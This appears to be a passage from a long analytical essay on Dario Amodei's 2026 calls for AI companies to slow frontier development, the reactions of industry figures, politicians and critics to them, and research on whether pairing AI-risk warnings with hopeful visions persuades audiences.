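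Yet the quick agreement may have had little to do with Amodei's reputation for moderation. Altman had already talked about pacing, and Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought Amodei's worries would be well received because others had "paved the way". He pointed to Jacob Coxon's blunt resignation post, which had appeared three days before the essay, and to the summer's hacks, which had made the danger real to people. If Alberto is right, the alarm raised by the post and the hacks explains much of the agreement that Amodei's supporters might credit to his restraint.

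Critics of his restraint can point to the eight months between the January essay and the September one. Mowshowitz had summed up January's message as a warning that AI might kill everyone, along with advice not to take this too seriously or propose anything too burdensome. In September Amodei feared that a swarm might be able to seize the internet in 6 to 12 months. By then he had treated a slowdown as unrealistic for about as long as he thought might remain before that danger arrived.

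Preparation also takes time, because governments cannot enforce a limit on how fast AI improves itself until someone invents a way to measure that speed. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

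The argument that time was lost seems strongest for this kind of preparation. In January, neither the attack nor the summer's acceleration had happened, and a demand for an immediate slowdown might well have failed. But Amodei could have asked for research into verification without slowing anyone down, even while he doubted that countries would ever agree. Fist and Khan recommend such preparation, through policies that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

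### "For too long the industry lied"

Amodei gave two television interviews that weekend. On CNN he said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but he would not put a single number on the danger, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. He said a 10% chance sounds like a roll of the dice, whereas the real odds depend on what people do. He put the chance of disaster as very low if they take the right path, but said it could be higher than 10% if they take the wrong one.

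This is clearer than the bare 25% he gave in 2025. But he didn't say how likely people are to take the right path, so viewers still couldn't tell how worried to be. He also called the overall chance of things going wrong "not all that high", which is odd given that he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

The next day, on the CBS programme Sunday Morning, Jo Ling Kent asked Amodei what he would say to someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT at home and is afraid. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) took its headline from his answer that "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) gives a fuller account in Spanish, in which he said that too much of the industry had tried to present the technology as positively as possible, but that Anthropic never had. Infobae's headline, that he "admits" the industry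 hid the risks, makes his answer sound like a confession, when he was mostly accusing his competitors.

"Lied" is a strong word for an industry whose leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023. That single sentence may not outweigh years of cheerful product launches, but it acknowledged the risk publicly. His exemption for Anthropic is also generous, since his October 2025 statement to reassure the White House left out loss of control. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private.

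The accusation also makes Amodei's hopes harder to believe. He told viewers that AI companies had misled them by talking up the technology, one day after publishing an essay that opened by promoting its benefits. He can reply that he also describes the risks, but a viewer who accepts the accusation has to take his word that he is the exception.

In the essay, his mention of the cures had shown his good faith when he asked companies to slow down. In this television interview, he used them to argue against a ban. He said that prohibiting AI would mean giving up its "incredible benefits" and medical cures while authoritarian countries carried on, according to N+'s *Pese a Advertir Riesgos, Fundador de Anthropic Descarta una Prohibición Total*.

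### Who agreed, and to what

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all backed a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, though they had partly different things in mind. Altman promised to admit evaluators and said companies could begin before governments changed the law. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about Amodei's main fear, that companies will use AI inside their own laboratories to build more powerful AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster.

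Mark Zuckerberg was less willing to support a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of a model and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

President Trump rejected the idea. He called fear of AI a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. His argument about winning resembles Amodei's view that democracies must stay ahead of China. The Chinese newspaper Global Times took the plan's emphasis on staying ahead as proof of bad faith and, in a passage Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

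Some critics accepted that Amodei was sincere but still objected. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not want the industry to police itself. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Amodei was very concerned but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish banks, but Anthropic's evaluators had no such power behind them.

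Amodei opened with cures, but Prasannarajan (2026) still concluded in *Alarmist Intelligence* that the public was getting "doomerism", the word Amodei dislikes most, in place of deliverance. The column, written for the Indian magazine Open, did note that Amodei wrote as both an optimist and a realist, and quoted his faith that humanity would prevail. Its main example was a prediction that AI might end the human race within a decade, which sounds more like Coxon and Hubinger than Amodei's essay. Prasannarajan did not distinguish between the three, and most of the religious language, including gods, commandments and heaven, was his own.

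Some politicians thought the request didn't go far enough. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until the country had comprehensive regulation. Sanders said drivers racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing off the accelerator.

### The sequel in November

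On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It also begins with medicine, this time with his career in biology and the diseases that had affected him and his family. He argues that people can make the risks of AI "very small" by making the right choices. He then proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance.

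He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", although his September plan included one as the highest level of agreement with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz took him to mean a pause without China, and asked him to say whether he would welcome one that included everyone.

Anthropic had also delayed some of its own work. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also held back general releases of new frontier models until it became better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a postponement is due to caution, but six weeks is a significant delay when competitors are this close.

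Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. Anthropic's own rule sets a wait of 14 days and exempts safety work. The difference fits his view that no company can slow down much unless its rivals have to do the same.

Mowshowitz supported many of the proposals, but he said the "most frustrating thing" about Amodei's essays was that Amodei felt obliged to open with AI's great potential and the assurance that all would go well if everyone did their jobs. He thought Amodei asserted this without arguing for it. The complaint is stronger in November than it would have been in 2024, when Amodei openly assumed that AI would be safe. His new opening moves from illness and cures to a claim that careful developers can make AI safe, and his family history is no evidence for that claim. Mowshowitz also found that companies were giving evaluators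 less access than they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Others doubted that the plan would slow AI enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to judge reliably what a model might do in future, so companies could continue dangerously with official approval. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected instead that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

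Charlie Bullock, who works on policy at the non-profit LawAI, thought the essay was very good but did not believe Anthropic would act on it. He said the company's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. In November Amodei argued for leaving states largely free to adopt stricter rules and promised to make a strong law one of his top priorities. To find out whether Amodei meant it, Bullock suggested writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

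## What research on persuasion says about paired warnings

Mowshowitz finds it frustrating that Amodei opens his warnings with AI's great potential, while Baker wants him to be more positive. They disagree about how the hopeful passages affect an audience, and neither has tested it. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, and since 2024 some researchers have run experiments on warnings about AI. None of the experiments described below used anything Amodei wrote, so applying their results to him takes some guesswork. A hypothetical example shows why the same hopeful essay could strengthen a warning for one reader and weaken it for another.

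### A careful observer, an alarmist or a promoter?

When the head of an AI company warns of catastrophe, a reader may see him in one of three ways. He may be a careful observer, who usually warns if the danger is real and seldom otherwise; a habitual alarmist, who would warn either way; or a promoter, who warns when it helps his company, whether or not the danger is real. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, leaned towards the last view in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), calling such warnings "part fundraising". Axios added that they could also be honest.

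The numbers in this example are invented. They illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate anything about Amodei.

| Kind of speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Chance of writing a utopian essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful observer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Habitual alarmist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Promoter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Only the careful observer's warnings depend on the facts. The reader can't tell which of the three kinds of speaker is giving the warning, so she has to average over them.

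Take a reader who mostly suspects alarmism. She thinks there is a 40% chance that he is a careful observer, a 50% chance that he is an alarmist and a 10% chance that he is a promoter. Her chance of hearing a warning is then:

- if the danger is real, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86
- if it is not, 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.58

The likelihood ratio is 0.86 divided by 0.58, or about 1.5. After the warning, she should multiply her odds that the danger is real by this ratio.

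She then learns that the same man has written a long essay about curing cancer and ending poverty, which an alarmist would rarely do. She multiplies her confidence in each kind of speaker by the chance that he would write such an essay, which gives 0.20 for the careful observer, 0.05 for the alarmist and 0.09 for the promoter. Dividing each by their total, 0.34, gives probabilities of 59%, 15% and 26%. If she repeats the earlier calculation with these probabilities, she gets 0.79 divided by 0.38, or about 2.1. The essay has made the warning more informative, even though it contains no evidence of danger itself.

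A reader who mostly suspects salesmanship might start with the same 40% for the careful observer, but 10% for the alarmist and 50% for the promoter. For him, the warning alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 divided by 0.42, or about 1.7. He expects a utopian essay from a promoter, so reading one raises his probability for the promoter to 68% and lowers it for the careful observer to 30%. The warning's likelihood ratio then falls to about 1.5.

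| Reader's main suspicion | Confidence that the speaker is careful, before and after the essay | Likelihood ratio of the warning, before and after | Belief in the danger, starting from 10%, with the warning alone and with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmism | 40%, then 59% | 1.5, then 2.1 | 14%, then 19% |
| Salesmanship | 40%, then 30% | 1.7, then 1.5 | 16%, then 14% |

The pairing helps with readers who suspect alarmism and hurts with those who suspect salesmanship. With these invented numbers, and 40% on the careful observer, the essay helps with any reader who puts the alarmist above about 21%, which leaves the promoter below about 39%. Different numbers would move that threshold.

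A proposal that a promoter would avoid, such as a tax on AI companies' profits, would be more convincing to a reader who suspects salesmanship. If a careful observer and an alarmist each had a 50% chance of proposing the tax, and a promoter had a 10% chance, that reader's likelihood ratio would rise from 1.7 to 2.3.

The example covers trust and belief, but not whether either reader would accept waiting longer for the cures. Its readers also update their beliefs by calculation, whereas real readers skim, get frightened or lose interest, so experiments are useful.

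### Fear works better with a remedy

Amodei wrote in 2024 that fear motivates people but that they also need hope. The largest body of relevant research concerns "fear appeals", messages that describe the harm people will suffer unless they do as the message recommends. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of groups that saw a frightening message with those of groups that saw a milder one or none.

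On average, fear moved people towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person in the frightened group was closer to the recommended view than about 61% of the comparison group. Results varied widely between samples, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

The effect was about twice as large, averaging 0.43 rather than 0.21, when the message included an "efficacy statement", which tells people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work. Messages with efficacy statements may also differ from others in other ways, so the statement may not explain the whole gap. But some experiments in the collection varied efficacy directly. In one from 2009, by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had almost no effect on people's intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was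 high (0.81).

An efficacy statement tells people how to avoid a danger and that they can do so, as in "You can stop smoking, and your lungs will recover." Amodei's upside narrative does neither, because it only describes a benefit, as in "Medicine will be wonderful in 2035." His remarks about remedies come closer, such as his claim in November 2026 that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz found that assurance unsupported, but it may be among the more persuasive things in the essay, since an efficacy statement can persuade people whether or not it is true.

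Amodei addresses most of his remedies to companies and governments. A reader who wants to act can do little except support a law. Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects for messages about one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for messages about repeated actions (0.43 versus 0.21). If that carries over to politics, Amodei may find it easier to win support for a single vote than for a slowdown that a country must sustain for years.

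They also compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, using 21 samples that included both. The average difference was −0.05, with a margin of error wide enough to allow a modest effect in either direction. This gives Amodei no reason to make his warnings more terrifying. It also doesn't support his theory that sensational warnings made a backlash inevitable, at least among individual readers. Such experiments would not detect a backlash among politicians and lobbyists.

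This research is hard to apply to AI mainly because 202 of the 248 samples involved health messages. People can usually protect their own health by changing what they do, but they can't avoid a rogue AI that way. One experiment in the collection, by Powell in 1965, tested separate threats to listeners, their families and the nation. The threat to the family moved attitudes strongly (0.84), and the threat to the nation hardly moved them at all (0.01). Each comparison had fewer than 30 people, so this is only a hint that people may not feel personally threatened by dangers to everyone.

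Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). She suggested also training people in the skills they need to change their behaviour. Like Amodei, she thinks fear should be paired with something else, but she recommends practical help rather than a vision of a better world.

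### Raising objections and answering them

The pairing might also work as a two-sided message, one that includes points against its own main claim. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of research on such messages covered 107 studies, conducted over 50 years with 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. He found that two-sided messages are more persuasive than one-sided ones if they also rebut the opposing view.

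An earlier review, *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, found that messages that raised objections and refuted them were the most persuasive. Messages that ignored objections came second, and messages that raised objections without refuting them were the least persuasive.

Whether Amodei's hopes make his message two-sided depends on what he is arguing for. If he is arguing that AI is dangerous, they don't, because a technology that could cure cancer could also be deadly. A two-sided message would include objections to the claim of danger, such as Yann LeCun's argument that AI won't do anything dangerous unless someone asks it to. Amodei raises and answers that argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as the research recommends.

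If he is arguing that companies should slow down, a serious objection is that this would delay cures. In September 2026 he opened with those cures and only partly answered the objection. For readers who notice the conflict, his message resembles the kind that did worst in the earlier review.

The worked example suggested that a speaker gains trust by saying what a promoter would avoid. A well-known 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and others tested a similar idea. *Being Human*, a psychology textbook from Rozenberg Quarterly, describes how a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. People tend to trust a speaker who has nothing to gain from what he says, and a criminal stands to lose from stricter policing.

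Amodei's case is less clear than the criminal's, because audiences disagree about whether his warnings harm his business or advertise it. His promises obviously serve his interest. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the persuasiveness of his calls for taxes and for a government power to block his products than for that of his promises.

However, praise for AI might still surprise someone who thinks Amodei hates the technology, because it would sound like a concession. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, and praise from a seller concedes nothing. How people take his enthusiasm will depend on whether they first noticed his reputation as a critic or his business.

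O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in designing persuasive messages, including whether to present one side or two. They found that the average differences were small and that communicators could not count on them, even after accounting for the conditions that were supposed to make one form work better. So even if pairing warnings with hopeful visions helps on average, it might do nothing for a particular essay or audience.

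### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether gloom motivates people or paralyses them. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested gloomy messaging and ten other approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one approach or to a comparison group that read a passage of literature, and measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort.

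The researchers measured effort with a dull task. Participants could search pages of numbers for certain combinations, and for each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

"Doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change had different effects on different measures:

- They increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other approach.
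- They reduced the number of trees people earned.
- They appeared to lower support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

Sharing takes almost no effort, whereas searching for numbers is tedious. If warnings about AI work similarly, they may spread widely without making anyone more willing to give something up. Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience, which shows how far an alarming message can spread, but not how many readers would accept waiting longer for a cure or paying more for a product.

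The result for effort is less certain than the one for sharing. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and tree planting came last in the survey, so people who had already spent several minutes on it may have wanted to finish. After the researchers adjusted for time, some approaches still had negative effects, but five others had positive ones. Gloom may have made people feel that planting a few trees was futile, as Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest, but the experiment could not separate that from impatience.

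None of the 11 approaches paired a gloomy message with a vision of utopia. In the one that raised support for policies most, people wrote a letter about what they were doing for the climate, which a child they were close to would read in the future. The letter raised support by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale and worked on nearly everyone, with the possible exception of the most convinced sceptics and believers. It also seemed to reduce tree planting. The exercise is a little like Amodei's idea that people need something to fight for, but it gave them a person to protect and had them describe their own actions, while he lists things that AI will do for them.

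Climate change differs from AI in two relevant ways. Average belief in climate change was already 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for persuasion. And switching to clean energy faster does not usually delay a cure for cancer, whereas slowing AI might. The lesson that carries over best is to measure belief, sharing, policy support and effort separately, because a message can improve one and harm another.

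Experts' intuitions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In a linked study, academics predicted the effects on American participants' beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could predict the effects on behaviour. Another climate experiment, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although major environmental agencies promote the method. Amodei's confidence that hope motivates people deserves similar caution until someone tests it.

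### Experiments on warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about extinction, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed mainly in content.

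The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In their second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but that result did not recur in the larger third experiment.

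This suggests that people can worry about more than one thing at a time, but it doesn't show that hearing a hopeful message leaves their fear unchanged, because Hoes and Gilardi never gave the same person headlines about both extinction and cures. Their headlines also had no speaker whose motives a reader might question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such results concern individuals, so talk of extinction could still affect what governments and funders pay attention to.

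In a side result of the third experiment, people rated AI's benefits as more likely than existential disasters, and thought AI more capable of producing the benefits. This is awkward for Amodei, who believes that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. If these participants were typical, the public already found the benefits easier to believe in, and he needed to do more to convince people of the risks.

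A more recent experiment used longer texts. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues asked Americans about AI before and after they read several pages of published articles (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). The analysis included 815 responses. Most participants read neutral explanations of AI that differed only in wording. For instance, one version said that nobody understands how AI models "think", and another said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions.

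The other 97 read excerpts about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" condition, and their views shifted substantially. The result suggests that an essay like *The Adolescence of Technology* could change minds in one sitting, and that its argument may matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. It is weaker evidence on Amodei's complaint against religious language, because nobody in the experiment read such language for comparison. The researchers also excluded people who did badly on a reading test, and asked for opinions immediately after the reading. Few people ordinarily read a warning that carefully, and their views may drift back within days.

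A survey at a Harvard event in March 2026 tested language closer to the kind Amodei dislikes. The audience heard a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from 89 people who completed the survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe loss of human power, if development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

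Blunt talk of extinction didn't repel these listeners. But they had chosen to attend, and their estimate started at 50%, twice Amodei's own figure for a disaster. No comparison group heard a gentler talk or one about cures. The survey also measured beliefs and priorities, and a politician deciding how to vote may respond very differently from someone at a book talk.

Persuading people that extinction is possible is also different from getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. It also identifies a group it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites" as especially receptive to messages about nearby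 harms and more likely to take civic action. People can evidently like technology and still want limits on it, which is encouraging for Amodei's general approach.

A consulting firm's research suggests the same. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The firm found that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all four groups. It begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the attack on Hugging Face before turning to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how a country would react, and a firm that advises on messages has some interest in finding one that works. Still, Amodei's September essay opens very differently, with the cures.

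Amodei's May 2025 warning about jobs is closer to the approach these two tests support. Headlines left out the prospect of a cancer cure, which he had raised alongside it, and on this evidence the job warning they kept may be more likely to influence people.

An online experiment about AI and the environment came closest to testing how hope affects support for regulation. People who read that AI would help the environment became more optimistic and less supportive of regulation, while those who read that it would do harm became more supportive. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Again, the experiment tested the hopeful and worrying messages separately, and electricity use is a much smaller matter than extinction. But the results suggest that when Amodei asks for a law, his hopeful vision could reduce support for it while his warnings increase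 it.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give everyone the same warning from a chief executive. One group would also read about future cures, another would read about a practical remedy for the danger, and a third would read only the warning. Before the reading, researchers would ask participants whether they think AI executives exaggerate the danger or oversell their products. Afterwards, they would ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they trust the speaker, and whether they would support a safety law that delayed a new medicine by a year.

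Such a test would need many readers, because the effect could easily be small. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations by the usual statistical standards. They would need about four times as many to test whether an effect of that size appears in people who suspect alarmism but not in an equal number who suspect salesmanship, which is still fewer than Vlasceanu and colleagues recruited for their climate experiment.

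### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls could help show which of those suspicions is more common, but those cited in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* (2026) mostly measure how much people dislike AI's effects near their homes and workplaces. In May 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. According to the Stanford AI Index, nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and only 5% expect it to create more.

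Platformer cites an estimate by Data Center Watch that local opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 American data centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Baker was therefore right that public opinion can hurt AI companies, but these figures don't show that Amodei's warnings are to blame. People may resent the companies for other reasons. Those living near data centres complain about electricity bills and constant noise. Demand from AI companies has also made memory chips scarce, and Apple has raised the prices of some computers by as much as 25%.

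The figures also don't confirm his own explanation, that there is a crisis of trust. A person might trust a company completely and still oppose its data centre because she doesn't want to live next to a noisy building. People who expect AI to destroy jobs may have believed Amodei's warning, or may have watched their employer stop hiring. Opposition to a data centre is also a poor measure of willingness to make sacrifices, since most neighbours give up little by keeping one away. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would accept slower medical progress in return for safer AI.

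When Sam Altman wrote in the Financial Times about AI's power to heal people, discover cures and create abundance, the Platformer columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, imagined people around the world asking "what benefits?" Polls like these miss that reaction. People who react that way to Altman may take Amodei's hopeful vision for more of the same before they reach his warning.
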